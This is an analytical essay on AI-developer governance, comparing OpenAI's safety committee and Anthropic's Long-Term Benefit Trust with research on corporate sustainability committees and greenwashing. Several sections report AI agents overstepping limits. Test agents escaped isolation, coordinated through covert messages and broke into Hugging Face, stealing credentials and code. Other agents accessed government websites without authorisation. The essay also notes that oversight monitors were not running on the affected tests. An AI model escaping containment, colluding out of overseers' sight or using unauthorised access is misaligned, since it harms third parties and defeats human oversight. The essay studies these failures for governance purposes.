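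Managers still make the first decision about each new model. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or a designated substitute decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can then intervene. This is roughly the division of labour that Fama and Jensen recommended, with outsiders checking what managers propose.

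### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2024 it planned to turn its business into a more conventional company, and its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had authority over the nonprofit and could object. Under the plan they accepted in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the new company's directors and can remove them, although it received only about 26% of the shares. The new company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must normally balance a public mission against shareholders' returns.

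The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the powers of the committee, which belongs to the nonprofit, not the company. The committee can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The company must also sign a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before making a material change to the committee's authority.

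The agreement also requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests. For example, if delaying a model by three months would cost $1 billion in sales, they may not count that loss as a reason to release it.

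This is much stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation, but a director could still claim that the $1 billion serves the mission, because customers would otherwise move to a less careful rival. The rule also depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates who criticised the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has never published its definition.

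### A chair who observes the company's board

Kolter is a director of the nonprofit but not of the company. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, without a vote, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety and security. The arrangement keeps him out of decisions about prices and fundraising. Its weakness is that he, like the company's own directors, still depends on managers for much of what he learns.

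At the start of September 2026, nine of the ten directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having business ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a firm that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's company is a major OpenAI customer.

The California agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent but lets the board decide who qualifies, much as the New York Stock Exchange does. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the agreement stronger than earlier proposals, but she finds it hard to see how directors who serve on both boards could avoid being "dazzled by the potential for profits". When CalMatters (2025) asked OpenAI how it would protect the nonprofit's independence, the company didn't respond.

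### Paul Christiano's appointment

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same conditions as the California agreement. Both required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

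Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from model evaluations and anything else involving OpenAI. He left OpenAI long enough ago to pass the stock exchanges' three-year test for former employees. The committee now has two career AI researchers who have worked on safety. If its other members haven't changed, though, three of the five still sit on the company's board.

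In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

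This standard is an unusual one for a new director to propose, because the company gets no credit under it for appointing him. It is also sensible, for the same reason that a company's carbon dioxide emissions are better evidence of its environmental performance than a rating that rewards it for having a committee.

### What the committee is known to have done

Outsiders have had little evidence of how OpenAI's safety committee acts. In November 2025, Kolter, who leads the committee, said it could request delays until the company took certain precautions, but he wouldn't say whether it had ever done so. He cited the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

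In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. On many other occasions, its requests for more information had held up a model without a formal request for delay. He said he had met no pushback.

The delays are good evidence that the committee doesn't simply approve whatever it receives. It's unclear how strict the committee is, because the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. A week's wait for a missing test result and three months spent fixing a dangerous flaw would both count as one delay. It would also help to know how many models the committee reviewed, since two delays in ten releases would suggest a stricter committee than two in fifty.

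The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for things they didn't mind giving. The California agreement lets the committee require a delay, while Kolter described requesting one. The difference would matter only if Altman refused a request, and as far as Kolter's testimony goes, he hasn't.

The agreement also obliges the company to publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain called for the first report, due around the end of October 2026, to list each time the committee had required a safety measure or delayed a release. Such a list would take little work and would let outsiders apply Christiano's standard. OpenAI could leave out technical details that might help attackers and still give the dates and the general reasons.

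### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known failure since the agreements involved models that OpenAI was still testing. On 21 July 2026, the company disclosed that these models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Not For Private Gain* describes about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that were supposed to work separately but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face made the attack public.

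OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, its staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble wasn't running on these tests.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. The company has said the committee would oversee its investigation.

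The power to halt a release couldn't have prevented the attack, because the agents did the damage before any release. Under the California agreement, the committee's authority covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it deploys them, so it may well have had the right to stop the tests. But OpenAI's engineers resumed the test three days after the server crashed, and a committee of part-time directors can't intervene that quickly unless someone alerts it.

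The committee might do better with its own staff. When OpenAI restructured, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire people. Ten months later, the Not For Private Gain review, which he co-wrote, found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit's first full-time hires, in March 2026, were mostly for grantmaking and general operations.

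The nonprofit could probably get staff for the committee if it wanted to. The California agreement requires the company to provide the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. But Taylor testified in the Musk case that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. If the other directors agree, they have little reason to demand staff for the committee.

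### The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. A week later, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

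*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns among the company's researchers and doesn't mention the committee. The committee may have asked for the delay in private, managers may have acted first because they expected it to object, or the committee may have had nothing to do with the decision. The delay is a substantive measure that outsiders can see, but they can't use it to judge the committee.

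### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

The committee needs employees who can tell it how dangerous a model is. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had done much of this work, assessing whether models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. According to the newspaper, OpenAI divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks.

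OpenAI denied this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told the technology site The Next Web on 18 August, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that neither side disputes how the company now divides the work.

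The dispute is partly about whether several leaders with the same boss still count as a team. Whether anyone combines their findings matters more to the committee. If a new model were slightly better than expected at both hacking and biology, each specialist might find the increase in their own area acceptable. Only a person who saw both results would worry about someone using the model to break into a laboratory's systems. According to OpenAI, Jain would be responsible for noticing that risk.

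### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company's main innovation was to combine this legal form with a trust that holds a special class of shares. The shares carry no right to profits, but they let the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees insulated from any financial interest in the company. This removes one reason to approve a profitable but risky product.

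The Trust's power grew in stages, and it can now choose four of the seven directors. In October 2026 it had filled only three of those seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. While the fourth seat was empty, the Trust's directors couldn't outvote the other three, and the chief executive could break a tie.

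Anthropic sold shares to the public the following month. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust still elects a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Daniela Amodei chairs the board.

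The filing also classifies Anthropic as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from most of its rules on independent directors, including those for board committees, but still requires an independent audit committee. Anthropic doesn't have to use the exemptions, and the Trust could choose independent directors anyway.

The founders may also be able to overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from an earlier version of the filing that they could if the employees joined them. The exact procedure matters, because a rule requiring nearly all employees to agree would protect the trustees much better than one requiring a bare majority, but the agreement that governs the Trust isn't public. In November 2023, most of the pressure to bring Altman back came from OpenAI's employees and investors, so overseers can't rely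 on employees to side with them.

### What the trustees know about AI

Mowshowitz also thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its membership supports that view. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees in October 2026: Stubbs; Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair. None of them made a career in AI research. Stubbs has at least spent decades judging scientific evidence, and Anthropic's president praised him for following evidence that contradicted the prevailing view in his field.

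The directors whom the Trust has chosen have similar strengths. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Chris Liddell is a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic emphasised that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. That experience is relevant because a drug company has to convince a sceptical regulator that a product is safe before selling it. But Dario Amodei probably knows more about AI models than the other directors, who are supposed to check his decisions.

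The fifth trustee's seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the California Supreme Court, had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But rules against trustees owning shares still leave a financial incentive if a trustee can later join the company's management. A waiting period of a few years before trustees could take such jobs would reduce that incentive.

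### Who can stop a release at Anthropic?

Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. The board could presumably still order managers to hold a model back, since it can dismiss them. The trustees have less direct power. If they learned a few days in advance that Anthropic would release a dangerous model, they could advise against it or replace their directors with people who would vote to stop it. OpenAI's committee could order a halt itself.

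Anthropic has consulted the trustees about changes to its safety policy and has sent them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. The trustees may therefore influence decisions they have no formal power to make.

Anthropic's directors also have more freedom than OpenAI's to decide how to weigh safety against profit. As directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation, they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its mission of developing AI responsibly. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts say this gives them wide leeway. One of the experts, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

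| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main oversight body | A safety committee of the nonprofit's board | A trust that elects a majority of the company's board |
| Independence | Two members serve only on the nonprofit's board; the others also serve on the company's | Trustees have no financial interest in the company; founders took part in choosing the first ones |
| Expertise | Two AI researchers, with members from business, law and the military | Global health, national security, economics and physics |
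| Power to stop a release | Explicit | Indirect, through the directors it elects |
| Public record | Two formal requests for delay by May 2026 | Appointments of directors |

Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX have no nonprofit or trust of this kind. Their shareholders elect the directors, who also oversee other large businesses, such as advertising, office software or rockets. A safety committee at one of these companies would answer to the board that is also responsible for the company's profits.

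### What California and the European Union require

Neither California nor the European Union requires a developer to have a board committee that can stop a release. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it, but the company can choose those practices.

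SB 53 gives directors a source of information that doesn't depend on managers' goodwill. Large developers must let employees who work on these risks report dangers anonymously. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing in a report. Blue Bell's board had no comparable source. But a quarterly report can come too late. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to its test on 27 June, and Hugging Face announced the attack 19 days later, on 16 July.

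The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about how well they follow their own frameworks. This is close to a ban on greenwashing for AI safety. According to Not For Private Gain, the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026.

Penalizing developers for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain considers the new document narrower and weaker. For example, the older framework covers models OpenAI uses only internally, while the new one applies mostly to models it releases. OpenAI could therefore break some of the promises in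 the older framework without violating the newer one.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the chapter on safety and security has to make someone responsible for overseeing the most serious risks. It can give this job to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. Like the Delaware duty of oversight, the code leaves most of the details to the company.

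Under the code, the people responsible for managing these risks should have enough staff, money, information and computing power. If OpenAI's committee still has no staff of its own, the company would have to show that the help the committee gets from employees is enough, even though those employees work for the managers whose decisions it reviews.

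## What the evidence on greenwashing predicts for AI safety committees

AI safety committees are too new and too few for the kind of statistical research done on sustainability committees. The older research still gives some idea of what to expect, because in both kinds of committee, part-time directors check what managers claim about risks to other people. It supports five predictions, some much better than others. The grades below are judgements about the environmental and workplace evidence and don't account for how AI differs.

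| Prediction | Main evidence | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowing that a committee exists is little help in judging a company | Small effects on the gap, in both directions | Strong |
| Outside pressure makes a committee more effective | Emissions, workplace safety and toxic releases | Moderate |
| Policies and reports change before outcomes do | One large study, in which injuries don't clearly fit | Moderate |
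| Independence without information doesn't help, and may add to talk | A theoretical model, company cases and small, mixed effects | Weak to moderate |
| A committee formed only to satisfy a rule may do nothing | An imprecise result from two countries | Weak |

### Having a committee

The gap between claims and performance differs very little between companies with a sustainability committee and those without one, and studies disagree about which group has the larger gap. Meqbel (2025), in *CSR Governance Committee and Carbon Emission Performance*, found that large and medium-sized companies with a committee had better carbon performance, while Orazalin and colleagues found no improvement. In Meqbel's study, carbon performance was better where the committee was larger, met more often and had an independent chair, so these details may be more informative than whether a company has a committee.

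AI developers already get credit in ratings for having a committee. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 developers' published safety policies. OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored 90% for oversight by a board risk committee, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. Like most ESG ratings, these scores depend largely on what companies write about themselves. Seven months later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models also got into other organisations' systems, though less seriously. Two cases are too few to discredit the rating, but OpenAI's score of 90% didn't mean that it had its tests under control.

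Anthropic's score would probably be higher today, because the company's October 2026 filing describes a board safety and risk committee (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). The score could rise before anyone outside the company knows whether the committee has changed a decision.

### Policies before outcomes

Chu and colleagues found more policies and training in the year after a company had a sustainability committee, but the 8.8% fall in emissions was statistically significant only in the third year. Injuries were lower by similar amounts in all three years, so the delay may apply mainly to improvements that need new equipment. Even so, an AI developer with a new committee will probably publish more about safety fairly soon, and those documents won't be evidence of fewer incidents.

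OpenAI has been slow to update even its policy documents. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI hadn't updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so the framework didn't mention the power to halt releases that the attorneys general had secured for the safety committee. OpenAI wrote its newer framework to comply with California's law and the EU's code. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, it promised to update the older one. In this case, a law and an accident seem to have changed the company's policies more than the committee did.

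### Pressure from outside

After companies adopted committees, emissions fell mainly in heavily polluting industries. Companies also reduced injuries and toxic releases more where directors had reason to fear the press, the courts or personal liability. The main exception is Chu and colleagues, who found no clear link between outside pressure and the size of the fall in injuries.

The evidence on greenwashing suggests that OpenAI's committee will have more influence while regulators and the public are paying attention. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Pressure may have helped the company's safety researchers win the argument for a delay, or it may have affected only the timing of the announcement.

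Anthropic's new shareholders can't apply much pressure through the agreement that governs its Long-Term Benefit Trust. To enforce the agreement in court, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the case, according to Sharma. Shareholders who don't meet these requirements can still sell their shares or use other legal remedies, but they depend on the trustees, the company or the founders to enforce the trust's terms.

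### Independence without information

Harris and Raviv's model implies that independent directors will accept moderate exaggerations when only managers know the facts. Taglialatela and colleagues found that companies with more independent boards communicated slightly more relative to their green practices. This fits the prediction that independence increases talk, but doesn't prove it. In the workplace safety study, by contrast, injuries fell when companies had to make their boards more independent, but those directors could compare managers' accounts with injury counts and federal inspections.

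AI safety committees have few sources of information independent of management. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* describes a committee that company leaders brief on the safety evaluations of major models. The committee therefore learns about the tests from the executives whose decisions it reviews. Replacing a member with a more independent director wouldn't change that.

### Committees that a rule requires

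The null result for mandated sustainability committees is too imprecise to show that rules don't work, and the American stock exchanges' rule on independent directors made workplaces safer.

A rule may also stop a company from dissolving its committee. Chu and colleagues found that companies later dissolved about 17% of the sustainability committees in their sample, often because they had dealt with the concerns that prompted them. Companies re-established only about a tenth of the dissolved committees. An AI developer might similarly lose interest in its safety committee after a quiet year or two. OpenAI created its committee voluntarily, but it now has to notify California's attorney general before making a material change to the committee's authority. This arrangement may work better than either a purely voluntary committee or one that a company creates only because it must.

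### Where AI committees have an advantage

A sustainability committee usually has to persuade someone else to pay for cleaner equipment. But OpenAI's safety committee can halt the release of a model itself, and two of its members are AI researchers. A release also happens at a definite time, so a refusal takes effect at once.

The earlier example of a committee that corrected 16.8% of false claims can show how much these advantages might matter. Suppose an AI safety committee has the same access to data and is equally willing to object, but understands 90% of what it sees and can always stop a release:

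share of dangerous releases stopped = 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 1.0 = 37.8%

That is more than twice as good. But if the committee sees the relevant data in only 20% of cases, the result falls to 12.6%, below the ordinary sustainability committee's. These invented numbers illustrate how poor access to information can cancel the benefit of expertise and legal power.

A safety committee could easily have poor access to information, because managers may not understand the danger themselves. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised communication and internet access in May 2026 but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. An honest briefing to the committee in June might have left out the most important fact about the tests.

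### Where they have a disadvantage

AI developers have no agreed measure of safety comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide. A power company can exaggerate its emissions cuts, but an outsider can estimate its emissions from the coal it burns. An AI developer can choose which dangerous abilities to test for, how hard to test and which results count as acceptable. A committee member who understands every number in the developer's report may therefore still not know whether it measured the right things.

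AI development also moves much faster. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put the interval between major releases at roughly 110 days. At that rate, a developer would make about ten major releases in three years, the time a committee seems to have taken to affect emissions. A committee with the power to stop a release could use it without waiting three years, but it might need that long to improve testing and make the company's culture more careful. By then the company would be testing very different models.

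Researchers won't be able to settle the question with statistics either. If three of six developers had safety committees, there would be a one in 20 chance that each of those three had fewer incidents than any of the others, even if committees had no effect. Selection could also bias the comparison, because the developers that create committees may already be more careful, or may be building more dangerous models.

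The worst harms are rare, so they provide the least feedback on whether a committee is effective. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year at a developer with an ineffective committee and 1% at a developer with an effective one. The chance of going five years without a catastrophe is 90% in the first case and 95% in the second, so someone who was 50% sure that the committee was effective should be only 51% sure after five such years. The directors would learn almost as little from those years as outsiders would.

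Smaller incidents can provide more feedback, but only if they have the same causes as large ones. BP's injury rates, for example, were a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. An AI safety committee could make the same mistake by watching how often a chatbot gives rude answers, when the greater danger is that agents escape from a test.

### The case for a board committee

Without a board committee, the chief executive usually decides whether a model is safe enough to release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the 12 developers it evaluated left their chief executives substantial discretion over these decisions. A chief executive who has promised customers a new model and reserved the computers to run it has strong reasons to accept a doubtful test result. Directors with no sales target to meet are better placed to reject it.

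Supporters of AI safety committees can point to OpenAI's, which formally requested two delays and held up other models with its questions. Employees may also raise more concerns if they know someone above the chief executive can act on them. Even a committee that never stops a release can have an effect, because managers may fix problems before it asks about them.

Board approval can also be useful where managers have a tempting argument for going ahead. Sharma describes one such case at Anthropic, where the chief executive and another senior officer normally decide whether the company's risk assessments and plans are adequate. But if they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little risk because other developers' systems are already dangerous, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. Any developer in a race could use that argument to justify almost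 anything, so it makes sense to require approval from people outside management.

A safety committee would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of a catastrophe even slightly and didn't discourage stronger safeguards, because five part-time directors cost very little compared with training a frontier model. Supporters therefore don't have to show that committees prevent most accidents.

### The case that committees only reassure outsiders

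Sceptics warn that lawmakers may be slower to require outside checks if they believe a committee has the problem under control. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes AI developers' voluntary safety policies as entirely self-referential, because the companies define safety, judge whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results. A committee inside the company does little to change this. Rosenbacke and colleagues use Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling to warn that a committee may exist without influencing anything.

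Developers' business plans also make refusal harder. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI help build better AI, which the company says it must do to avoid losing to its rivals. A director who stopped this work would be rejecting the strategy the company has just described to investors, which is a bigger step than postponing one product and losing some sales.

The quality of the people matters too. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's choice of trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Outsiders can't easily see how that choice is working out, because companies don't have to publish much about how they are governed, as the tax scholar Ellen Aprill also told Stokel-Walker.

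Sceptics sometimes overstate their case. OpenAI's leaders regularly have to meet the California and Delaware attorneys general, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds no forum where developers have to justify their safety decisions. Nothing about the meetings is public, so it's hard to know whether the officials ask difficult questions.

Outside supervisors can fail as well. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Moving the power to say no from a board to a regulator wouldn't guarantee that anyone used it.

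Much of the disagreement is about whether a committee adds to outside oversight or replaces it. OpenAI's committee has done some of both. Its legal powers come partly from an agreement with public officials, but those powers were also among the concessions that made a restructuring critics opposed acceptable to the officials.

### Auditors who report to the board

Much of the recent research on AI governance addresses the problem of access. One proposal is internal audit, which most listed companies already have. Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check whether the company's controls work and report to the board, not only to the managers they are checking. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argued that internal auditors could find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact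 for whistleblowers.

Gomez and colleagues divide auditing into three levels. Auditors can check the model, for example by testing whether its safeguards block dangerous requests. They can check the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring. Or they can check the company's decision-making, including whether warnings reach the board and who can overrule a safety decision. Checks on decision-making cost less and remain useful for longer than tests of the model, which need scarce experts and go out of date quickly because people find new ways around its safeguards.

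At OpenAI, an audit of the surrounding systems might have been most useful. An auditor could have discovered that the monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack just by comparing a list of current tests with a list of the tests the monitors covered.

Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that independent checks at AI developers extend to the companies' governance or to compliance with their own safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice may change this, because developers that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage the most serious risks and reporting the results to the board or a similar body, though they don't have to use internal auditors.

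An annual audit would miss a lot, because a developer would release about three major models between audits. More frequent audits take up engineers' time, and giving auditors access to a model's code and logs increases the risk that someone steals the code or logs. Schuett also warned that managers can capture an internal audit team, for instance by controlling its members' careers. If the chief executive decides the chief auditor's bonus, the auditor may just repeat to the committee what management has already told it.

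Outside auditors would have less to fear from the chief executive than internal auditors, but they have trouble getting access to the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that most outside assessments rely on public information and products, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the rest. It proposes giving auditors secure access to non-public information so they can check developers' safety claims. The committee would benefit from using both kinds of auditor, since outside auditors can be blunt about problems that internal auditors know where to find.

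Rosenbacke and colleagues want to go further and give an independent team inside each developer the authority to halt certain actions, such as a very large training run. All the developers would contribute to a fund that pays the team. The team could react much faster than part-time directors. But developers would have to let people they can't dismiss interrupt their most valuable work, so they are much less likely to adopt this voluntarily than they are to adopt internal audit.

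### What would tell the two views apart

Outsiders could learn a good deal from a few facts that developers can publish without helping attackers.

| What to look for | If the committee constrains managers | If it mainly reassures outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release decisions | It delays some models or attaches conditions to them | It approves whatever managers propose |
| Reasons | The company gives dates, the problem and what changed | The company publishes general statements about safety |
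| Staff and advisers | The committee has its own | It depends on people who report to managers |
| Evaluators | Members question them without managers present | Members hear a management summary |
| Safety claims | Incidents rarely contradict them | Incidents repeatedly contradict them |

The number of releases a safety committee stops is not enough to show whether it works. A committee that never stops a release may be either effective or inattentive, and frequent stops could come from a strict committee or from a company that keeps proposing unsafe releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting the decisions that changed after someone challenged them, including cases where managers released a model with fewer abilities because the committee had doubts. The company would have to record each challenge before the decision, because otherwise it could later describe ordinary changes as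 responses to the committee.

A developer can also test a power that it hasn't needed. Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept a rehearsed stop if independent observers had watched it. The committee could order a halt to a harmless training run without warning, and the observers could time how long the engineers took to obey. The test would show whether anyone knew how to carry out the order, but not whether directors would give it when billions of dollars were at stake.

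Sharma proposes that before approving a launch, directors ask the chief financial officer what a 90-day delay would do to cash, customers and pay. If a delay would cause a financial crisis, the power to delay is of little use. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026 and roughly $800 billion in commitments for computing. It could probably afford to hold back one model for three months, especially as its existing models would keep earning money. A long pause across the company would be harder to afford.

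The committee's resources would be easy to report. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to publish how much money and how many staff it gives the committee, so that outsiders can track both from year to year. It also calls for an account of how the company told the committee about the events before the Hugging Face attack. The committee needed better judgement if it heard about the suspicious activity in June and let the tests continue, but better information if it heard nothing until July.

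Checking safety claims against later incidents comes closest to measuring the gap between what a company says and what it does, but it works only for specific claims. OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring the AI systems it uses internally, and its monitors then didn't run on the tests that went wrong. The lapse reflects badly on the company but doesn't make its statement false, because calling monitoring important isn't the same as promising to monitor every test. If OpenAI had claimed to monitor all tests of its most capable models, the incident would have shown the claim to be false, and a committee that had approved the claim would have had to explain why.

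Comparing developers by incident counts can also make those that search for incidents look worse than those that don't. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. To compare developers fairly, outsiders would need to know how many tests each had searched and who searched them, as well as how many incidents they found.
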